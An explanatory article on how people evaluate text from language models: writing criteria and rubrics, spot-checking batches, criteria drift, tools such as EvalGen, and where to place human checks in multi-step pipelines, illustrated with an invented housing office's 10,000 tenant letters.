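# How people check text written by language models: setting criteria, spot-checking and regenerating

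## What does it mean to support a person who checks generated text?

Evaluation support is the set of methods and tools that help a person judge text from a language model and act on that judgement. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Hospitals use these models to draft clinical notes, universities use them to answer students' questions, and public bodies use them to write to the people they serve. The models often produce more text than anyone can read, but someone still has to decide what good output is, choose which outputs to check, and deal with the bad ones. This person, the reviewer, can accept, correct or reject what the model produces.

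### Ten thousand letters

The example used throughout is invented. A housing office has a model write 10,000 letters to tenants and applicants, each from one case record. Unknown to the office, 30% of the 300 letters in one language group are defective (90 letters), as are 2% of the other 9,700 (194 letters). In total, 284 letters are defective, or 2.84% of the batch.

The office needs criteria to call a letter defective. A criterion is a single stated requirement that an output either meets or fails, such as giving the same reply deadline as the case record. A defect is a failure to meet a criterion that matters; a clumsy sentence may break a style rule without making the letter defective. A cohort is a group of cases that share a feature, such as language, age or document type. The 300 letters form one cohort. An office that saw only the overall defect rate of 2.84% might well be satisfied,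 even though three in ten people in that cohort received a defective letter.

Checkers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of defective outputs they pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs they fail. Suppose someone read all 10,000 letters with a miss rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of 5%. They would catch 213 of the 284 defective letters and pass 71. They would also reject 486 of the 9,716 good ones, so about seven in ten rejected letters would be good. Because good letters outnumber defective ones by 34 to one, even a small false rejection rate creates a lot of wasted work.

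### Why the letters need checking

A model can write a smooth, well-organised letter that contains a wrong date. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), a review, describes model output as often indistinguishable from experts' writing. It also reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the source, in 1.47% of 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences from model-written clinical notes. They judged 44% of these hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%.

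Omissions deserve particular attention because models can make many of them and they are hard to notice. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compares physicians' ward-round records for poisoning patients with records from two models of late 2025, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models fabricated information about as often as the physicians did, roughly once in every four records, but made more than twice as many omissions (1.45 and 1.62 per record, against 0.68). A reviewer who reads only a finished letter to a tenant may catch a garbled sentence or an implausible date, but needs the case record as well to notice that the letter fails to mention a document the tenant must send in.

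All of this applies even if models write at least as well as people. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that AI-written letters scored higher than manually written ones in some studies, but that fluent AI-drafted notes can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

The same request can also give a different text each time. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run of a repeated prompt gave a new text, in tests of two small and now rather old models. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the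 text can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He at Thinking Machines, describes sending a much larger model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because the server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. With calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

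A reviewer who approves a letter has approved only that text. If the office runs the same case record through the model again, somebody has to check the new letter.

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so checking them differs from checking arithmetic, where a computer can compare an output with an answer key. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) places summarising among the tasks that have no single correct output but do have limits on what is correct. A summary can be worded in many ways but must stay faithful to its source. Similarly, the office has no master copy to compare the housing letters with, so it has to check each letter for properties it has chosen.

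### Where a person can step in

A person can act at seven points in the life of such a batch, and reading finished letters is only one of them.

The office begins by setting criteria. It then has the model write a pilot batch, perhaps 50 letters, and reads them all. A fault in the instructions tends to turn up in many letters, so the office can find it with little effort by reading the pilot. Reading the pilot may also change the reviewer's mind about what a good letter is (criteria drift). A pilot is weaker at finding problems that affect small cohorts, because 50 letters picked at random would include, on average, one or two from the language group of 300.

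Many systems write in several steps, each using the output of the one before. One step might extract dates and sums from the case record, another draft the letter, and another translate it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues surveyed 107 papers on such workflows and found that early errors cascade into later steps. Some of the systems they surveyed let users inspect intermediate steps and redo a part before the rest goes ahead. This could save the housing office a good deal of reading, because a wrong deadline is much easier to see in a list of five extracted facts than in the fourth paragraph of a letter.

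After the model has written the letters, the reviewer can spot-check them by reading a sample to judge the whole batch. The reviewer can also compare cohorts to see whether letters in one language or about one type of case fail more often than the others. After either check, the reviewer may have the model regenerate a letter, which means writing it again with or without changes to the model's instructions, sources or settings.

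The next step is to monitor the tool after release. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells departments to test a tool fully before deployment, check the live tool regularly and let users report problems in a way that prompts a human review. For chatbots, where nobody can review an answer before the user sees it, the playbook calls for human control at other stages. The housing office is in an easier position because a letter can wait a day for review. It would be unwise to rely on complaints instead, because a tenant whose letter left out the right of appeal may not know there is anything to complain about.

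### Approving every letter or supervising the batch

The office could require a person to approve each letter, which would take 500 hours at three minutes a letter. Or it could let the letters go out by default and give a reviewer the power to stop or change them. People usually call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) define them precisely in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop, even if signing has become routine. A person is on the loop if the process runs by itself and the person can prevent, modify or override its output, like someone at a switch.

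Spot-checking a batch before release is hard to classify in this scheme. Baum and Laux count it as on-the-loop oversight with a delay, and distinguish it from periodic review after outputs have taken effect, which can improve only later outputs. Yet if no letter goes out until the reviewer signs for the batch, the signature looks like a gate by their definition. Their remark that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process seems to resolve this. The reviewer is in the loop for the release of the batch but, since nobody has read most of the letters, on the loop for each letter.

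People who approve output all day may come to accept it despite visible signs of error (automation bias), so requiring approval for every letter may be less safe than it sounds. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write that an approval step people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". They studied on-the-loop review, in which tutors checked an AI learning assistant's answers after students had seen them. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of the assistant's conversations with 159 students and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The course used the feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

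Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a wider framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. They define human oversight as deliberate activity to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its success by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They then separate three layers:

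- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight looks at behaviour across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. The example is a designer who sees a model's performance drift and eventually retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

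These are roles, and one person may hold several. In the housing office, a single spot-check can serve both real-time and systemic oversight. If the reviewer reads 200 letters before they are posted and corrects the wrong deadlines, that is real-time oversight, and it protects the tenants concerned. If the reviewer also notices that the wrong deadlines cluster in one language, holds back all 300 letters in that language and has the instructions changed, that is systemic oversight, and it also covers letters nobody has read. The corrections alone would achieve little, because with a random sample of 200, the 9,800 unread letters would still contain about 278 of the 284 defects.

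Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem in which the overseer gathers cues until they justify intervening. On this view, support has to make the cues available, which for an omission means having the case record to hand. It also has to help the reviewer notice a cue and interpret it correctly, since a wrong deadline could be an isolated error or part of a fault that affects a whole cohort. The reviewer then needs the authority to hold the batch and a practicable way to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of human control.

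### Where the practice came from

Much of this is older than language models. In crowdsourcing, a requester sends small tasks, such as labelling images or translating sentences, to many online workers whose skill and motivation the requester does not know. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines the quality of a task as the extent to which the output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. The methods it surveys include mixing in control questions with known answers, taking a majority vote among several workers, and filtering out outputs that fall below a threshold. Because expert reviewers are expensive, some requesters have them read only part of the output.

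The methods don't transfer perfectly to models. Three workers each bring their own knowledge to a question, but three runs of one model may differ in little more than wording, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that designers have to build in diversity deliberately. Control questions work better for checking facts, such as the deadline in a letter, than for checking a whole letter.

In October 2023, twelve researchers at Microsoft introduced the term "co-audit" for tool-assisted checking of AI-generated content (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023). *Co-audit* describes several tools, including ColDeco, which helps people check spreadsheet calculations that a model has written as code. In one example, a user wants the initials of everyone in a table. ColDeco sorts the rows into two groups by how the code behaves on them: rows with an abbreviation, and rows where the code wrongly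 returns a missing value. The user can then check a few rows from each group, which is similar to comparing cohorts. Gordon and colleagues limit co-audit to the output of a specific interaction, whereas evaluation support also covers the batch. They distinguish co-audit from evaluating a system as a whole, but they do ask how such tools could handle large volumes.

They picture the work as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds and the user audits the response. The user may be satisfied, find a mistake or realise that they asked for the wrong thing. For example, a housing reviewer could find that every letter matches its case record, and only then realise that tenants need a telephone number to ring, which the instructions didn't mention.

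## How do people decide what counts as good output?

A general request for good output becomes a criterion only when someone specifies what a reviewer should look at and what would count as a failure. If the manager of the housing office asks only for "a clear, accurate letter", two reviewers can disagree about the same letter. One might fail it because a sentence runs to forty words, while the other passes it because everything in it is true.

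For "accurate", the office has to say which facts matter and where the correct ones are. For "clear", it has to say what a tenant should be able to do after reading the letter. Four criteria might come out of this:

1. The reply deadline in the letter is the date in the deadline field of the case record.
2. The letter contains the office's standard paragraph on the right of appeal, word for word, in the language of the letter.
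3. The letter asks for every document that the case record lists as outstanding, and for no others.
4. The first paragraph tells the tenant what the office has decided and what to do next.

Code can check the first two if it recognises each language's date formats and fails any letter in which it finds no date. The third needs judgement, because the record may list "proof of income" where the letter has "your last three payslips". The office could let code check this too by requiring letters to use the record's terms. Someone has to read the letter to check the fourth.

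A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for applying them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three kinds. Holistic rubrics use one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics break quality into yes-or-no questions. The office's four criteria are atomic, which makes it easy to see where two reviewers disagree. But a letter can meet all four and still be insulting, so reviewers also need somewhere to record faults that no criterion covers.

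To find out whether two people apply the criteria alike, the office can have them grade the same 40 letters separately. If most letters are good, the overall agreement rate will overstate how well the reviewers agree on the bad ones. For example, if each reviewer fails four letters and two of these are the same, they agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%, but on only two of the six that either of them failed. The other four are worth discussing because they show where the wording of a criterion can be read in two ways.

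Written criteria do not guarantee consistent grading. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who graded chatbot answers against written criteria in successive rounds. They often confused one criterion with another, and tended to judge an answer's credibility by how many sources it cited rather than whether they were authentic. Over time they grew more familiar with the criteria but did not necessarily grade more accurately.

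Some qualities are also hard to judge by a fixed threshold. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked finance professionals to comment on company briefs written by models. Clarity and brevity were among the qualities they praised most often, but what counted as short enough depended on how much information the question called for, so no single word limit would have worked.

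People find it hard to write criteria for output they have not seen. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners who tried EvaluLLM, a tool in which one model compares the outputs of others. The practitioners had to describe a good news headline in an empty text box. One said it was hard to decide, even privately, "what it means for a title to be good", and one struggled because they had to enter criteria before seeing any headlines. The practitioners tended to begin with objective qualities such as accuracy and leave style for later. They expected to need several rounds, and many would have liked a template to adapt.

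### EvalGen: grading first, then choosing the checks

Developers often have a language model check output automatically, but the checking model can make the same sorts of mistakes as the model it checks, so someone has to review its verdicts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps a person turn criteria into automatic checks and then measures how well the checks agree with that person's own verdicts.

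The user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. They can let a model suggest criteria, write their own, or grade at least five outputs before thinking about criteria. GPT-4 bases its suggestions on the prompt and writes them in plain language. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria and chooses whether code or a model will check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each of which is either a short Python function or an instruction for a model to answer true or false.

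The user grades outputs while EvalGen writes and runs the candidate checks. The screen shows one output, with the prompt and the input beside it, and two buttons marked Good and Bad. The user gives one verdict on the whole output and can go back to change it. The tool alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine. When the user presses "I'm Tired", EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the candidate check that agrees best with the user's grades, and displays a report card.

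Agreement has a precise meaning here. A set of checks rejects an output if any one check fails it. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the set rejects, or 1 minus the miss rate. The false failure rate is the false rejection rate under another name. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

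A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two numbers. A set of checks that rejects everything has an alignment of zero despite its perfect coverage. A set that passes everything also has an alignment of zero.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier method that generates its criteria without asking anyone. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, write 100 product descriptions from Amazon listings and reviews, and extract facts from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand.

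| Task | Method | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| Medical transcripts | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical transcripts | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |

SPADE's nine checks caught fewer bad outputs than EvalGen's four, even though adding a check to a set can't reduce the number of outputs it rejects. Some of SPADE's checks were unrealistic. One was a Python function that searched the descriptions for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". For the same purpose, EvalGen selected a prompt asking a model to judge whether the description was positive throughout.

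Neither method did well in absolute terms. EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad product descriptions but also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the transcripts, each method caught 9 of the 27 bad outputs. The comparison probably favours EvalGen somewhat, because the team that graded the outputs also wrote EvalGen's criteria. But EvalGen used only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them.

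The alignment score also does not depend on how common defects are. About half of the product descriptions were bad, but under 3% of the housing letters are. Checks with the same coverage and false failure rate would still have an alignment of 66% on the letters, but they would reject about 3,800 good letters while catching 207 of the 284 defective ones. Only one rejected letter in twenty would be defective. An office with mostly good output should therefore set a strict limit on false rejections before it looks at alignment, and EvalGen lets the user set one.

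### How criteria drift

Nine practitioners who had built products on language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They had to write checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how closely the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They were less sure that the checks agreed with their own grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings of that agreement ranged from 1 to 6, with four above the midpoint, four below it and one on it.

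Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five reinterpreted existing criteria, and some participants changed earlier grades. Two had begun with the rule that every name the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

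A short criterion can leave a lot open to interpretation. Every participant wanted no hashtagged names in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another that it should write "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol, so only the second got the check they wanted. One participant, puzzling over the hashtag rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

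Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but work out what those criteria are by saying what is wrong with particular outputs. They call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fix criteria completely before reading outputs.

Although this alone would allow criteria to settle after an hour or two of grading, Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would, because the participants had adapted their criteria to one model's behaviour on one prompt, and a new model or a revised prompt changes that behaviour. They compare this to a court, where the standard for a hard case keeps developing as new cases arrive, and to teachers who amend a marking scheme after finding a common error and then regrade.

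The first part of the argument seems right and matches what Pan and colleagues heard in their interviews. The second is more speculative, because a 40-minute session on an unfamiliar task can't show that criteria never settle. The claim is also more plausible for some criteria than for others. Reading more letters is very unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether the deadline should match the case record, but a reviewer's idea of a clear first paragraph could easily change after twenty examples.

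It also matters how reading the output changes the criteria. A reviewer may notice a requirement that was there all along, such as a telephone number for tenants to ring, or may have to decide what a vague criterion means in a borderline case, as with the hashtags. Both changes improve the criteria. The move from "every name" to "most names" is harder to assess, because the two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict or may have got used to what the model produced.

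### What experts, lay users and models ask for

The EvalGen participants knew how to build software but had no particular expertise in names on Twitter. People with professional standards might have firmer criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026) with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received dietary advice or tutoring. Each person worked through three scenarios, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They first saw only the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read answers from three models and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria. Five models went through the same two steps.

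The experts wrote criteria that included knowledge missing from the prompt. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. Lay users asked for plain language, a layout they could follow and advice they could afford to act on. The models mostly restated the prompt as requirements, for example that the answer should give "clear, actionable dietary advice" to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

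Reading the answers changed what the experts paid attention to. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. Experts and lay users both reacted to errors and gaps in the answers. One dietitian added a rule against recommending a paleo diet after seeing an answer that did so. The models' new criteria instead described what the answers already contained, and sometimes contradicted the experts' criteria. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

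Szymanski and colleagues draw from this a workflow in stages:

- Domain experts write criteria from the task alone, before they see any output. If there is money for it, they return later to look slowly for errors and omissions, without giving quick scores.
- Lay users contribute after they have seen output, during the usability tests that a developer would run anyway.
- Models draft routine criteria from the prompt, also before any output exists, and help people to turn vague preferences into precise statements.

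In the housing office, experienced officers would write down what a letter about rent arrears must contain before the model wrote one, and a few tenants would read pilot letters and say what confused them. The recommendation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting criteria led to better grading. Their groups were also small, and the models they used dated from 2024 and had only a minimal prompt.

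### Do criteria fitted to the output excuse its faults?

In the second phase of that study, the criteria of experts, lay users and models became more alike, often because all three sets came to reflect features of the answers being judged. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some apparent criteria drift is overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting a set of examples so closely that the result does badly on new ones. If so, people who revise their criteria after reading a model's answers may come to prefer what the model already does.

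The office can revise its criteria on one set of letters and measure quality on another. Its reviewers read the 50 pilot letters, change the criteria as much as they like, and regrade any they graded under the old wording. Then they freeze the criteria and apply them to a fresh sample. If they keep wanting to make exceptions, the criteria fitted the pilot letters but not the task.

Freezing the criteria protects against quirks of the pilot sample, but not against a fault that runs through the whole batch. Suppose every pilot letter doesn't state the decision until the third paragraph. After reading 50 of them, the reviewers soften the fourth criterion to "the letter tells the tenant what the office has decided". The fresh letters have the same fault, but they all pass the frozen criterion, so the office records a low defect rate.

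To catch this, the office needs a standard that the outputs haven't influenced, which is a good reason to follow the advice about experts and keep their original list. Reviewers who want to relax a criterion could write down why and ask a colleague who hasn't read any of the letters whether the reason is convincing. Tightening a criterion needs less scrutiny because it can't excuse a fault, though it may lead reviewers to reject more good letters.

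People's standards can also change while the wording of their criteria stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and may vote that both are bad. They used only votes on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

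Arena voters follow no written criteria, and they choose their own questions. Reviewers' standards for a clear opening paragraph might well rise in the same way, but their standards for a criterion such as the deadline would probably hardly change. The same correction could also work for reviewers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other models to estimate each month's shift and then subtracted it, which reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

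The office can do something similar by keeping 20 pilot letters and mixing them, unmarked, into later samples. If reviewers failed two of these letters in March and nine in June, they have become stricter, so a higher failure rate among new letters may not mean that the model has got worse. This method depends on reviewers not recognising the old letters. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this kind of change in individual raters. Participants rated the same control idea in two waves, and the analysis subtracted each person's change on that idea from their second-wave ratings of ideas from an AI system.

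### Building a rubric from experts' comments

An expert who cannot list criteria on request can usually say what is wrong with a draft, and many organisations have years of such comments in the margins of old documents. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a rubric from such comments and then test it. Given a draft, a passage and the rubric, a model predicts what the expert wrote about the passage and lists the criteria it used. Another model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The method then revises the criteria behind the poor predictions, splitting those that are too broad and adding any that are missing. The process repeats for ten rounds.

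Each criterion includes examples, the conditions under which it applies, the concern to raise, and the boundary between it and neighbouring criteria. This format is also good for criteria that people write. In one case, a rubric for reviews of research proposals grew from five items to nine when it was refined. The additions included a criterion against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

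Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain came from the seven tasks that Yoshida and colleagues constructed by generating comments from an existing rubric. In cybersecurity, for example, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. On the two tasks with comments from real reviewers, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The method can probably recover a consistent set of rules from comments that follow one, but real reviewers' comments may not.

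It also starts from passages that someone has marked, and nobody can mark a missing sentence. A housing office that learned its rubric from margin notes might end up with many criteria about wording and few about omissions. The list of outstanding documents would have to come from somewhere else.

Ling and colleagues recruited more experts and asked each to do less. 411 finance professionals wrote 3,853 short critiques of model-written briefs answering 520 questions. For each question they reviewed, they compared three briefs side by side, chose the best, and said what they liked and what they would change, all in under five minutes. A model then used the critiques to revise an existing rubric. It kept each criterion or strengthened it with the experts' points, and added a new one only where the critiques exposed a gap. Collecting the critiques took 21 days.

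These quick comments gave little detail. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or no longer than five words. The experts also disagreed. In the pilot, a single brief won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of 101 questions, and Ling and colleagues think some of this disagreement reflects legitimate differences in professional approach. A rubric that merges all the comments can hide those differences. When a model analysed the critiques, it also inferred expectations that the experts had not always stated, such as comparisons with a company's competitors. These may be good ideas, but someone should check which new criteria come from an actual comment and which the model added.

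### Can a model write the rubric alone?

Expert rubrics can take a lot of work to write. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues. A model can instead write the rubric from the task description, and the result usually looks sensible.

Rubrics written by a model can nevertheless make judgements worse. The same survey reports an experiment by Shen and colleagues on JudgeBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written without further safeguards, which is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Chen, Han and colleagues say such rubrics are weak because they favour surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements,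 such as whether a task is feasible or safe.

In *RubricBench* (2026), rubrics that the judging model wrote for itself raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and about 19 for a DeepSeek model, compared with no rubric. The best of these set-ups still only reached the high fifties, against about 85% with rubrics written by people. The gap was widest on safety questions, where accuracy was 25 to 30% with self-written rubrics and above 90% with human-written ones, which specified when a model should refuse. Overall accuracy stopped at about 85% even with human-written rubrics, which suggests that models also make mistakes in applying a good rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) found only moderate correlations (0.33 to 0.55) between scores from model-written rubrics and scores from human-written ones.

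So a model-written rubric may be better or worse than none, depending on the task and how it was produced, but in these comparisons model-written rubrics fell well short of human-written ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method for repairing a rubric by splitting coarse criteria into finer ones and flagging any that systematically favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It also warns that too much splitting yields criteria that track quirks of the sampled answers, such as their style, which is the same overfitting that can affect human reviewers.

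It is still reasonable to have a model write the first draft of the criteria, as EvalGen does. The practitioners who liked its suggestions still deleted some and added one or two of their own. But their satisfaction is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because someone who reads a plausible list first may not think of what it leaves out. It would be safer for the housing officers to write their own list before they look at the model's.

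According to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, it is still an open question whether such editing brings a generated rubric up to the standard of an expert one at an acceptable cost. The review proposes testing separately whether the rubric measures what the task requires, whether the grader applies it correctly, and whether the final grades improve when a human examiner works with it. For the letters, the last test would have officers grade one set without a rubric, a second with the model's draft, and a third with the draft after they had edited it. All the grades would then be compared with those of an experienced colleague who had used their own rubric.

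## At which stages, and on how many outputs, should a person look?

Suppose the housing office's system writes each letter in four steps. It extracts the facts from the case record, works out what the tenant has to do, drafts the letter and translates it. If each step is right 95% of the time when its input is right, and no step repairs an earlier error, about 81% of the letters (0.95⁴) will be sound. A batch of 10,000 would then contain about 1,850 defective letters. Each step would have to be right about 99.3% of the time for the batch to contain only 284, as in the running example.

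This multiplication needs success rates measured inside the pipeline, which an office that tests each step separately may not have. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that a model's errors are not independent, because misreading one constraint can spoil everything that depends on it. If the same difficult case records cause errors at several steps, fewer letters are affected, and the share of sound letters could be anywhere up to 95%. But pipelines can also lose information between steps, which a test of a single step would not show. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), pipelines lost up to 40.5 percentage points of accuracy at these hand-offs because the later step no longer had the original problem. Restoring it was part of the remedy, and the housing office could similarly pass the whole case record to the drafting step along with the extracted facts.

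### Early checks and final checks

Besides saving reading, an early check stops later steps from building on an error. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a four-step pipeline in which models extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion, the analysis derives a growth rate from it, and the report attributes the growth to supply chain problems. GPT-4o, with no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the extracted figures but only 50.9% in the final report.

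Singh and Pawar then added a small program that compared numbers with the correct ones. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with checks after every step, 16.2%. The check after the first step caught 75.4% of the errors by itself, and all the checks together caught 76.9%.

This comparison exaggerates the importance of placement. Nothing in the pipeline could correct the errors that the end check flagged, so that check had little chance of reducing the number that survived. In an earlier experiment with a similar number-matching program, Singh and Pawar found that the program detected 91.9% of the errors after the first step and still detected 67.1% in the final report. That drop is a fairer estimate of how much detection is lost by checking only at the end. An office that checks only finished letters could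 still find most wrong figures if it has the case records and can send letters back.

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested an early check by a person. The pipeline rewrote a CV to suit a job, wrote interview questions from the new CV and gave feedback on the answers, so an invented certificate could lead to an interview question about it. Takano, the only reviewer, corrected each CV before the next step used it, which reduced unsupported or distorted claims from 6.88 to 2.82 per CV. Three-quarters of the corrected CVs still contained at least one such claim. In a separate condition with no reviewer, stricter instructions to the model reduced the number from 6.80 to 0.92. It makes sense to improve the instructions before paying someone to correct the same fault in every output.

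An early check also helps only with errors it can recognise. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), code checked steps of mathematical work as models wrote them and immediately flagged any mistake it found, but accuracy rose by just 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

Some defects arise only late in the process. A reviewer may approve all five facts, and then the drafting step may leave one out or the translation may turn "within 14 days" into "after 14 days". *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports a series of checks on a system that turns a manager's request into a plan and simulates it. All 12 outputs checked for format passed, but 13 of 27 cases failed a check of their meaning. Three of the seven cases that produced simulated results broke operating limits, which nobody could have seen before the simulation ran.

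Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had people choose the question, choose the method and decide whether to publish in an AI research workflow. One run proposed to study the effect of rural health insurance in China on inflammation. The question was reasonable, so it was approved at the first stage. A later test showed that the insured and comparison groups had been diverging before the insurance began, and the person in charge refused publication. Of 20 runs with the human decisions, 4 had a critical failure, compared with 7 of 20 without them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

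If the office can do only one check, it should probably compare finished letters with their case records, because a finished letter can show an error from any step. Checking the extracted facts as well would be better, at least in the pilot. Many organisations may be doing neither. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting online services, and found that most pass model output to another service with no explicit human step.

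### Spacing a fixed number of checks

With four steps, there are few places to put a check. A long report or a large website may take dozens, and a reviewer who can step in only a few times has to choose when. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat this as a problem of minimising a total cost. A model produces a piece of work in T stages for a person who knows what they want but has not described it fully. The person reviews the work at K of these stages, and the model revises it after each review. Their argument rests on three main assumptions:

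- The expected error in a stage grows with the number of stages since the last review.
- A review reduces the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction of what it was.
- Later reviews cost more, because the person reads the whole draft so far.

They prove that in the best schedule, the gaps between reviews never get shorter, up to the last review. Reviews come close together at the start and then spread out. They call this the nonuniformity principle.

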